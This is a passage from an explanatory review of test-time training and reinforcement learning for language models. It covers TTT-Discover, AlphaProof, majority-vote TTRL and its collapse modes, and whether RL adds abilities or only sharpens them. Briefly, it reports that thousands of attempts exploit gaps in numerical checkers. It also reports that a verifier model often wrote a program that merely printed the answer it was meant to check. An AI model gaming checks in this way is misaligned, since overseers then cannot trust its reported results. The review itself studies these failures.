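In Best-of-25,600, the model's weights stay frozen and every attempt starts from scratch, so it differs from TTT-Discover in two ways. On the Erdős problem, this baseline still beat AlphaEvolve and made more than a third of TTT-Discover's improvement. For TriMul, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the combinations separately. The times are in microseconds and come from their own timing program, whose figures differ slightly from the competition's.

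| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| RL on average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| RL with the entropic objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions cut the running time by 61% on its own, while training alone cut it by about 1%. When the model could reuse solutions, adding entropic training cut the time by a further 42%, but adding ordinary RL cut it by only a further 4%. So the weight updates mattered here only when combined with reuse and a suitable objective. These figures compare the best kernels from what appear to be single runs on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

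*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion with much smaller models. Its method also keeps a store of programs and trains on a single problem. In one task, a program must fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2.35 over three runs after 200 training steps. With frozen weights, it averaged only 2.10 after 600 steps, which gave it three times as many attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.63598 with training and 2.63595 without. The best known answer is about 2.63598, so the larger model had almost no room to improve, and the result doesn't show whether training would help it on a harder task.

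Two control experiments help to explain the smaller model's gain. In the first, every attempt started from the original program, and the trained model did worse than the frozen model with its store of programs. In the second, Wang and colleagues rewarded any well-formed edit, whether or not it improved the answer. On another autocorrelation problem, where lower is better, training with this reward scored 1.678, about the same as no training (1.677), while training with the real reward scored 1.641. The model was therefore learning more than how to format its edits.

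### Later systems and cheaper training

By October 2026, other systems had beaten at least two of the TTT-Discover records. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) retimed the TriMul kernels on one H100 set-up. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,262 µs, which differs from its competition time because the software versions were different. The leading public entry took 1,128 µs and Jiang and colleagues' own kernel took 1,129 µs. CORAL, which uses the newer model GLM-5.2 with frozen weights, produced a kernel that took 1,180 µs, so a better model and a better search can outdo weight updates to a weaker model. Jiang and colleagues also raised the score on AtCoder contest 58 to 850,082,731. They did not attempt the Erdős problem or contest 39, so the January figures for those two were records when published but may have been beaten since.

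Guidance-TTT splits the work between two models. A small adviser model with 8 or 14 billion parameters suggests what to change, and frozen GLM-5.2 writes the code. Only the adviser is trained, so comparing it with a frozen copy shows how much the training contributed. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, scored out of 100, the trained 8-billion-parameter adviser reached 91.9 and the frozen one 84.9. Training made only a small difference on TriMul, where the time was 1,226 µs with the trained adviser and 1,257 µs with the frozen one. Showing the adviser a summary of a second earlier solution helped more on that task, cutting the time to 1,167 µs, but it lowered the packing score to 82.1.

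Splitting the work also saves money. With gpt-oss-120b writing the code for the packing puzzle, a run cost about $120 and scored 83.2. Training gpt-oss-120b itself with TTT-Discover cost $283 and scored 83.7. Part of the saving comes from making fewer attempts, 3,840 instead of 25,600. When the small model trained to write complete solutions by itself, it scored only 41.6.

### Training on variants of a hard proof

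TTT-Discover needs rewards that distinguish between mediocre and good attempts. A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so if all 512 attempts at a theorem fail, each gets a weight *w* of exactly 1, *w* − 1 is zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gets round this by also training on related problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The network suggests the next steps, and a tree search explores where they lead. If the search fails, a Gemini model writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and intermediate results. As an invented example, if the problem is to prove that *n*³ − *n* is always divisible by 6, a variant might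 be to prove that it is always divisible by 2 or by 3. The software generates more variants from the promising ones, over as many as 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands for each problem.

AlphaProof then attempts the original problem and its variants repeatedly. Lean checks each attempt, and the network trains on every successful proof or disproof. The easier variants give it proofs to learn from long before it can prove the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, training for two to three days on each. It didn't solve either of the combinatorics problems.

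Hubert and colleagues also tested the method on 258 past IMO problems and 189 from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. They report computing time in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

| Method | Average chip time per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, frozen weights | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
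| Search, frozen weights | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Test-time RL solved about 15 percentage points more of the IMO problems and 17 points more of the Putnam problems than the longer search did, but it used 1,000 times as much computing. At 500 TPU-days per problem, the whole IMO set comes to about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof's main RL training took.

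Increasing the search budget 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, raised the IMO score by 10.5 points, or roughly 4 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, another thousandfold increase, to match test-time RL's budget of roughly 500 TPU-days, would add about 12 points without any training, compared with the 14.6 that test-time RL added. The same calculation for the Putnam gives 13 or 14 points, against 16.7. This is a crude extrapolation, and search may well have levelled off long before then. Hubert and colleagues say that test-time RL often solved problems that more search could not. But the table has no run with frozen weights at anything close to 500 TPU-days, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the weight updates.

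The benchmark runs also trained on many target problems at once, so practice on one problem's variants could help with another. The gains varied by subject. In the supplement, Hubert and colleagues report that the IMO algebra score rose from 53.1% with the longer search to 72.6% with the most test-time RL, while the combinatorics score rose only from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Putnam geometry score fell from 39.5% to 35.0%, a drop of about one problem out of 20.

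Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, trains on its own attempts at a proof and its parts. It writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas (smaller results that lead to the main one), and searches for a Lean proof of each, as the Harmonic Team (2025) describes in *Aristotle*. If the main problem remains unsolved, the system retrains the model on traces of these searches and tries again. A lemma from one failed plan can then help with another. Aristotle solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, using a model with more than 200 billion parameters. Harmonic reports that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original could not solve with the same search budget. That would be the matched comparison missing for AlphaProof, but *Aristotle* doesn't report how many problems these were, or how many of the five IMO solutions depended on retraining.

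### What this kind of training needs

All these systems rely on a checker that is hard to fool, because thousands of attempts will find any gap between the score and what the designers wanted. Lean leaves very little room for such gaps, while numerical checkers leave more. Wang and colleagues found errors in AlphaEvolve's published checker for one of the autocorrelation problems, so it was scoring a slightly different problem. The organisers of the TriMul competition pointed out that TTT-Discover's kernel stores some numbers at reduced precision. The rules allow that, but it could cause trouble in a full-scale program. The biologist who reviewed the cell-data result warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to better biology. Many everyday tasks have no such checker, and a model that trains on its own unchecked answers has a much less reliable signal.

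The reward also has to show progress before the problem is solved. Running times and numerical bounds do this on their own, while AlphaProof uses variants of the problem to measure progress on proofs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit their method to continuous rewards and name yes-or-no rewards as the main problem for future work.

Checking 25,600 kernels is practical because a computer can test each one quickly. It would be infeasible if each attempt needed a week in a laboratory or an expert's judgment. The approach also makes sense only for problems where one good answer justifies using hundreds of dollars or, in AlphaProof's case, hundreds of TPU-days.

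A success on one problem is weak evidence that the model has become more capable overall. The headline figure is the best of thousands of attempts, and the entropic objective favors one excellent result even if the average is poor. The output is a proof or a program, which remains useful after the developer deletes the weight update. For example, TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel also beat the best human entry on an A100 chip, although training had timed kernels only on an H100. This shows that the kernel works well on other hardware, but not whether the trained model has become better at writing other programs.

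ThetaEvolve provides the best evidence of wider improvement. Wang and colleagues froze the 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained on circle packing and tested it on new optimisation problems. Its average results were clearly better than the original model's and often matched those of models trained directly on the new problems, although its best results improved only slightly. But the new problems closely resembled circle packing. In each, the model edits a short program to improve a numerical score, so it may have learned a useful routine for that kind of work. The results don't settle whether RL can give a model abilities it didn't have before, which would take tests on quite different tasks.

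## Can a model improve by training on its own unchecked answers?

Proof checkers and speed tests can check answers to only a small share of the questions people ask. Without a checker, a model can train on its own answers if the software treats the most common answer to each question as correct. This method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), has tripled some small models' scores on a mathematics contest. Much of the gain comes from the model more consistently giving answers it could already reach. When the model's most common answer is wrong, the training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

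### How a vote replaces the checker

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, gave models the questions from a benchmark without the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the software extracts the final answer *ŷ*ᵢ from each one. The most common final answer becomes the label *y*, and each solution earns the reward

*R*(*ŷ*ᵢ, *y*) = 1 if *ŷ*ᵢ = *y*, and 0 otherwise

An RL update on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely. The updated model then writes new solutions for a new vote, and the cycle repeats. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard American school contest. They then tested each model on the questions it had trained on. The table gives pass@1 before and after training, in per cent. AMC is an easier contest than AIME, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level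 multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
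| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

A fair baseline is the same vote with frozen weights. Zuo and colleagues report that on AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score after training was over 20 points higher than its 16-answer vote before training. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) measured a much higher score for the frozen vote, 49.4%, slightly above the trained model's 48.9%. The frozen vote also scored higher on AIME 2024, by 19.2% to 15.8%, and was clearly worse only on MATH-500, by 65.0% to 73.0%. If their baseline is right, voting without training would have given this model all of its AIME and AMC gains. The trained model needs only one attempt per question, but that saves computing only on questions that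 arrive after training.

The training does carry over to other questions. Liao and colleagues found that TTRL on the 30 AIME problems alone raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 32.7% to 65.5%. The model can hardly have learned that much mathematics from 30 problems without their answers. It probably learned to state its answer and stop. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, and its solutions to the easiest averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens.

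Ordinary fine-tuning teaches this too. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to the version of this model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. That version scored 73.2% on MATH-500 before TTRL, about the same as the untuned version after TTRL. TTRL raised its score to 77.9%, a gain of about 5 points, compared with 40 for the untuned version.

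### What happened to individual problems

Training a model on its own unchecked answers can raise its average score while making it worse at some problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked every problem in MATH-500 and AIME 2025 while three models trained. Across the three, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems before training and continued to do so, newly learned only 0.7%, and got worse at 21.6%. Their average scores over four benchmarks still rose by 6 to 38 points.

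The pooled figures hide large differences between models. On MATH-500, which supplies 500 of the 530 problems, 53.8% of the problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The size of the damage is also uncertain, because the per-problem figures don't match the average scores. On the problems where Llama got worse, its accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on average. Even if it had started at 100% on all of them, its final MATH-500 score could be at most about 31%, but Lin and colleagues report a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives at most 74%, compared with a reported 81.0%. The average scores may come from earlier checkpoints, before the worst of the damage. Wang and colleagues' experiments with the same Llama model on MATH-500 also seem to show less damage. The model still solved about 90%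 of the problems that its original vote had solved, and it solved some new ones.

Lin and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B rose from 3.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, a contest that the pooled figures leave out. Sharpening alone could produce a rise that large, although the result seems to contradict the 0.7%. For example, a model with a 9% chance of solving each of 11 problems and no chance on the other 19 would average 3.3%. If training raised its chance on each of the 11 to 100%, the average would become 36.7%, but the frozen model would almost certainly have solved each of those 11 at least once in 64 attempts.

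Lin and colleagues call a problem newly learned if accuracy on it starts below 15% and ends at 50% or more, which would include all 11 of these. But their starting figure is the average over the first three checkpoints, so a problem the model learns quickly can count as one it could already solve. This probably happened on MATH-500. They class 74.4% of its problems as reliably solved by Qwen3-4B from the start, meaning at least 70% of the time, yet the untrained model averaged only 52.9%. Both figures could describe the untrained model only if it solved nearly all of those problems almost exactly 70% of the time and failed nearly everything else.

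The limit of 3,072 tokens per answer probably explains much of the early rise. Qwen3 models tend to reason at length, and a solution that is cut off before it states an answer counts as wrong. When Zuo and colleagues gave the larger Qwen3-8B up to 32,768 tokens, with its long reasoning switched on, TTRL added about 10 points on AIME instead of 20. Learning to fit answers into the limit helps users who have to work within it, but it is not new mathematical ability.

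### How a wrong answer takes over

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, with the other 30% scattered over many answers. The vote will usually pick the wrong answer, so the update rewards it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect on a single question. If *p* is the winning answer's share, a complete update changes it to

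*p*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *p* · e^(1/β) / (*p* · e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

where β sets how strongly the training resists change. If e^(1/β) is 2, the winner's odds double in each round, and every other answer shrinks in proportion.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.07% |

Real training takes one gradient step per round and moves only part of this distance, but in the same direction. The right answer has its best chance in the first round, when it beats the wrong answer by luck about 15% of the time in a vote of 64. If it wins, its share rises to 46% while the wrong answer's falls to 31%, and later rounds will tend to reinforce the right answer. After one complete update toward the wrong answer, the right answer's chance of winning the next vote is well below one in a thousand.

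Lin and colleagues observed this pattern and named the early period the "correct-answer extinction window". On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the final third of training. The winning answer also stopped changing from one round to the next, which software can monitor without knowing the right answers. Their method, TTRL-Guard, gives less weight to votes whose winner keeps changing, gives a small reward to strong minority answers, and skips most updates once a contested vote has settled. It cut the share of Llama's MATH-500 problems that got worse from 60.2% (including milder declines) to 28.0%, and raised the score from 52.1% to 57.3%.

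A wrong vote does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered. At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total, so when the vote was wrong, most of the other solutions were also wrong and correctly received zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In the 40/30 example, only 30% of the rewards are right. The 92% makes the rewards look better than they are, because it consists largely of zeros, and whenever the vote is wrong, every solution that earns a 1 is wrong.

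### Why more votes fix only one kind of error

A vote can fail because the model's most common answer is wrong, or because a small sample happens to favour a different answer from the one the model gives most often. Wang and colleagues separate the two mathematically for questions with two possible answers. If each attempt is right with probability ρ, the chance that *m* votes miss the model's most common answer is at most

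exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²)

When ρ is 60%, this limit falls from 28% with 64 votes to 0.6% with 256, so extra votes make the label much more reliable. When ρ is 40%, the most common answer is wrong, and extra votes make it more likely to win. In the 40/30 example, going from 64 votes to 256 raises the wrong answer's chance of winning from about 81% to 97%.

Disagreement among the answers can reveal an unreliable sample, but even strong agreement doesn't show that the majority answer is right. Wang and colleagues' own method therefore makes gentler updates when the vote is close and doesn't try to correct wrong majorities. It could not prevent a collapse when Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on AIME 2025. The majority answer was almost never right, and agreement climbed towards 100% as accuracy fell to zero.

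### Adding a check from outside

Breaking this loop takes evidence that doesn't come from the vote. Some methods also train the model to verify answers, but *TRUER* (2026) points out that wrong votes can carry over into the verification because the labels used to train it come from the same votes. Liao and colleagues instead used a small coding model to turn each solution into a Python program that recomputes the answer. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one.

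The check doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose that, of 100 solutions, 40 give the same wrong answer and 30 give the right one. If the check passes 20% of those wrong solutions and half of the right ones, and each solution that passes gets five votes instead of one, the right answer wins with 15 × 5 + 15 = 90 votes to 8 × 5 + 32 = 72. Liao and colleagues' verifier judged only 73% to 75% of solutions correctly. Giving extra votes to the solutions that passed worked better than counting only those solutions, because a verifier this unreliable rejects many right answers.

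The tool check beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but only modestly, raising each model's average by 1.5 to 2.9 points. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.8% to 20.8% and Qwen3-4B from 36.4% to 40.0%. Qwen3-4B still reached 39.8% when it wrote its own checking programs, so the gain didn't depend on knowledge from another model. A half-billion-parameter verifier lowered the average of a model of the same size from 15.7% to 14.3%. The verifier often wrote a program that just printed the answer it was supposed to check.

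Here too, a frozen model did about as well as a trained one on some benchmarks. Using the same tool-weighted vote over sixteen answers to each problem, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME and 51.5% on AMC, compared with 20.8% and 50.9% after tool-checked training. Training was clearly better only on MATH-500, where the trained model scored 74.6% and the untrained one 65.5%.

The check made the most difference on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Plain TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's score from 52.1% to 48.6%. When the verifier translated each solution into formal logic and a solver tested it, training raised the score to 78.5%. A logic solver is similar to the verifiers in the previous section, and the gain was correspondingly large.

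### When wrong votes cancel out and when they add up

The 40/30 calculation treats each question alone, but a real update combines many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, combined 256 questions per update and found that a question's own label typically caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. In the first batch, the vote was wrong on 76 of the questions they could compare, yet the combined update pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of those. This happens because errors on unrelated questions push the model in different directions and largely cancel, while the useful part of the signal adds up.

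To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted the true labels. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the rewards left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong solutions over long right ones destroyed it. They expect self-labelling to fail when the same misconception affects many questions, or when training returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate. Lin and colleagues may have found so much more damage because their runs repeated questions in this way, with 8 questions per update and 30 to 60 passes through each benchmark.

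Learning that carries over between questions is the best evidence that voting can raise ability. Wilson et al. found that, on problems outside the training set, wrong majority answers became right about three times as often as chance variation in the samples would explain. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. Its highest-scoring attempts on all six were mostly wrong, but the training still corrected its answers to two problems it had not trained on. On the trained problem, sharpening is the usual result. In a wider test on 25 problems, training changed whether the model's top answer was right in only three cases. Sharpening also has a drawback. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that standard label-free training severely reduces pass@*k*.

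The gains don't last. On a set of 17,000 problems, He and colleagues found that training on votes at first worked as well as training on true answers, but performance then declined even as agreement kept rising. Their most stable settings delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Models trained on very small sets usually avoided this general collapse, although the failure on AIME 2025 shows that training on just 30 problems can still ruin a weak model.

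Wang and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of where the risk lies, because they report final checkpoints rather than the best ones. Plain TTRL improved scores in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and in the other seven the score fell or training collapsed. Two of the seven were on AIME 2025, with models that had started below 1%. The other five were on multiple-choice tests, where wrong answers are more likely to match because there are few options. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, which offer up to ten options, leaving it close to the score expected from random guessing. Agreement among a model's answers can rise whether training succeeds or fails, so a developer needs at least some questions with known answers to tell which has happened.

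## Do the gains shrink in larger models, and are they new abilities?

In the most direct study of whether gains shrink with model size, test-time training helped large models less than small ones. But the largest language model updated in that study had 7 billion parameters, and gains from other methods don't decline steadily with size. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. For models that already reason at length, most of the evidence from mathematics and physics suggests that RL makes existing abilities more reliable. The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that chain several skills or searches together.

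### Why a small model gains by specialising

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, explain test-time training as a way to compensate for a network's limited capacity. A network uses one set of weights for every kind of input. If it has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, the concepts overlap, and weights that suit one topic interfere with another. Brief training on material close to the question can improve accuracy on that question while reducing it on other topics, even if the material isn't new to the model.

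In the mathematical version, each input activates a few of *d*₁ concepts, and the right output is a weighted sum of them. The model sees the concepts only through *d*₂ features, where *d*₂ is much smaller. Hübotter and colleagues work out one artificial case in full, in which the best single linear model has an average squared error of

1 − *d*₂/*d*₁

With 4,096 concepts, the general model's error is 0.875 with 512 features, 0.5 with 2,048 and zero with 4,096. A model fitted only to the question's neighbourhood makes no error in this case, even with few features, so the advantage of specialising shrinks as the general model grows.

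They tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A pretrained network represented each photograph as 512 numbers, and a second network converted these into 4,096 possible concepts, with 16 active at a time. For each test photograph, the software found the 50 most similar training photographs and trained a new final layer on those alone. Accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 71.3% for a single final layer trained on all the training photographs. The 50 photographs in a typical neighbourhood activated about 180 concepts, but about 40 were enough. This fits the claim that a local problem needs only a small part of what the model represents.

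The specialised layers did worse on images they weren't specialised for. On handwritten digits, the general layer scored 98.6%, and specialising it for each test image raised accuracy to 99.0%. But when Hübotter and colleagues ran ten of the specialised layers on the whole test set, they averaged 36.4%. On ImageNet, using the original image descriptions, accuracy fell much less, from 78.3% to 77.0%. A developer who kept such updates in a shared model would probably make it worse for most users, so these gains give little reason to expect a deployed model to improve steadily.

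The scaling experiments used image networks of different sizes and Qwen2.5 models for text. For each of 1,796 test passages, the software retrieved 50 similar passages from a store of 210 million and trained the model for one gradient step on each. Training improved predictions at every size tested, for both images and text, but the improvement shrank as the models grew.

### Larger models

The researchers stopped their text runs at 7 billion parameters because that was the largest model they could train on one consumer graphics card, though the frozen models they used for comparison went up to 32 billion. In the image experiments, they updated only the last layer. They also trained on the nearest neighbours of each question, whereas other methods use an ARC puzzle's own examples or a verifier's scores. The narrowing they found therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for every method in this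 field.

With some other methods, larger models gained more. When agents trained on their own work while repairing software, the 27-billion-parameter model improved more than the 9-billion-parameter one. Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH-500 by 27 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 20. However, the larger model started slightly lower, and part of such gains comes from learning to finish an answer.

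Starting scores complicate all these comparisons. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of math problems combined into one, then tested them on combinations of three. The table compares these models with models trained using ordinary RL.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary RL | RL on combined problems | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% | 29.1 | 49% |
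| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% | 27.3 | 51% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% | 10.3 | 34% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% | 19.9 | 48% |

The 14-billion-parameter model gained the least, but it had also started with the highest score. The 30-billion-parameter model started lower, and its errors fell by nearly as large a share as those of the two smallest models. A model's room for improvement seems to matter here at least as much as its size.

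*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for a method that doesn't change the weights, in models of up to 235 billion parameters. On school word problems, the gain fell from 13.2 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.9 at 70 billion. But the method removed 41% to 54% of the errors in models with 32 billion or more parameters.

Some weight updates may work better in larger models. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model sees a demonstration in its prompt, and training then teaches it to give similar answers without the demonstration. The method is limited by how well the model can learn from the demonstration in its prompt, and larger models are usually better at that.

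Researchers have run test-time weight updates on much bigger models, including TTT-Discover's, with 120 billion parameters, and Aristotle's, with more than 200 billion. Neither project compared models of different sizes. No public study appears to have measured whether the gain from these updates shrinks, levels off or grows as model size increases to frontier scale.

### The case that RL only sharpens

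A higher score after RL can mean that the model solves new problems or that it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If RL adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the same model before RL, no matter how many attempts both get.

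An invented benchmark of 100 problems illustrates what they found instead. The base model solves 50 problems on half its attempts, the next 40 on 5% of attempts, and the last 10 never. After RL, its success rate rises to 80% on the first 50. On the next 40, it rises to 30% for 20 problems and falls to 0.1% for the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 46% |
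| 4 | 54% | 65% |
| 16 | 72% | 70% |
| 64 | 88% | 71% |

The RL model is the better choice for a user who takes the first answer, but the base model is better for someone with a proof checker and enough computing power for 64 attempts. The RL model could still solve the 20 problems whose success rates fell, but it would need about 700 attempts at one of them for an even chance of success.

Sampling only a few answers per question during training can produce this pattern. If the model solves a question 5% of the time and training samples eight answers, all eight fail in 66% of cases. The model then learns nothing from that question, while updates on other questions continue to change its behavior.

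Yue and colleagues found such crossovers in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses could explain why the base model solved more problems when given many attempts, so the researchers read its working on the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was valid.

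*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those pass@64 scores would match 20 and 19 correct answers out of 30, so the whole decline may come from one problem. The paper's conclusion that RL "does not expand" ability needs stronger evidence.

If Yue and colleagues are right, RL on a deployed model's own attempts can improve its capabilities only up to a limit, which evaluators can estimate before release by sampling the frozen model hundreds of times. That limit may still be far above the performance users see. For example, if a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, raising the success rate of each step from 70% to 95% raises the chance of completing the task from 3% to 60%. Sharpening alone could therefore turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that is useful or dangerous.

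The ceiling also applies only to training on the model's own attempts. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, improved results no matter how many attempts the model was given.

### Longer training and earlier training

Supporters of prolonged RL (ProRL) replied that earlier runs had stopped too soon, and reported that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested this and many other claims by comparing 20 released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their base models. Yang divided each gain into finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (being right after finishing) and reach. Reach is the number of problems that the RL model solves and the base model gets wrong in all eight attempts, minus the number that the base model solves and the RL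 model gets wrong in all eight.

Reach, or solving problems the base model could not, added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. At tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing more answers within the limit. When the base model already had enough tokens, most of it came from solving problems more reliably. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. After further sampling and reading, only five still appeared to be beyond the base model, which solved many of the others when given more attempts.

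The later version of ProRL did somewhat better than this average. On three problems that its base never solved, it succeeded in at least half its attempts, and there were no problems where the reverse was true. When measuring reach, Yang excludes any problem on which the base ran out of tokens in any of the eight attempts. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL's reach to 6.7 points, but bases given more tokens usually close most of that gap. Across all 20 models, the number of training steps barely correlated with reach (0.13). The models also differ in data and method, so this is only moderate evidence that longer training isn't enough.

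Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, instead blame the fine-tuning that usually comes before RL. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on school word problems from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 rose too. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. A 4-billion-parameter model gained no more from RL than the small one. Adding mathematical text to the small model's pretraining increased the gain considerably.

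This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still found crossovers. One difference is that they allowed hundreds of attempts, and many of their curves crossed only after tens of attempts, whereas Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. In any case, the models that companies serve have already been fine-tuned, so if Bansal and colleagues are right, further RL on them should mostly sharpen existing abilities.

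### Chained searches and combined skills

Agents may be an exception, because one action can reveal information that makes the next possible. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director takes two searches, and the second depends on the result of the first. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on 200 search questions. They gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

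Out of 100 chained questions, the number the agent could solve at least once rose from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. A split that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The agent also gained five and lost one on questions with two independent searches, and the combined split of ten to two would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Mathematics scores didn't change. Fine-tuning on demonstrations for the same 200 questions lowered the chained total to 73, so how the agent learned mattered as well as the data.

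*KARL* (2026) describes a larger search agent built on GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of RL, its best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. A related experiment used questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Although these questions were left out of training, the trained agent solved 37.2% of them at least once. That gain is useful, but 16 failures don't show that the base model lacks the ability. A model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 16 about 72% of the time. Sampling the base model many more times would show whether RL had taught the agent something new.

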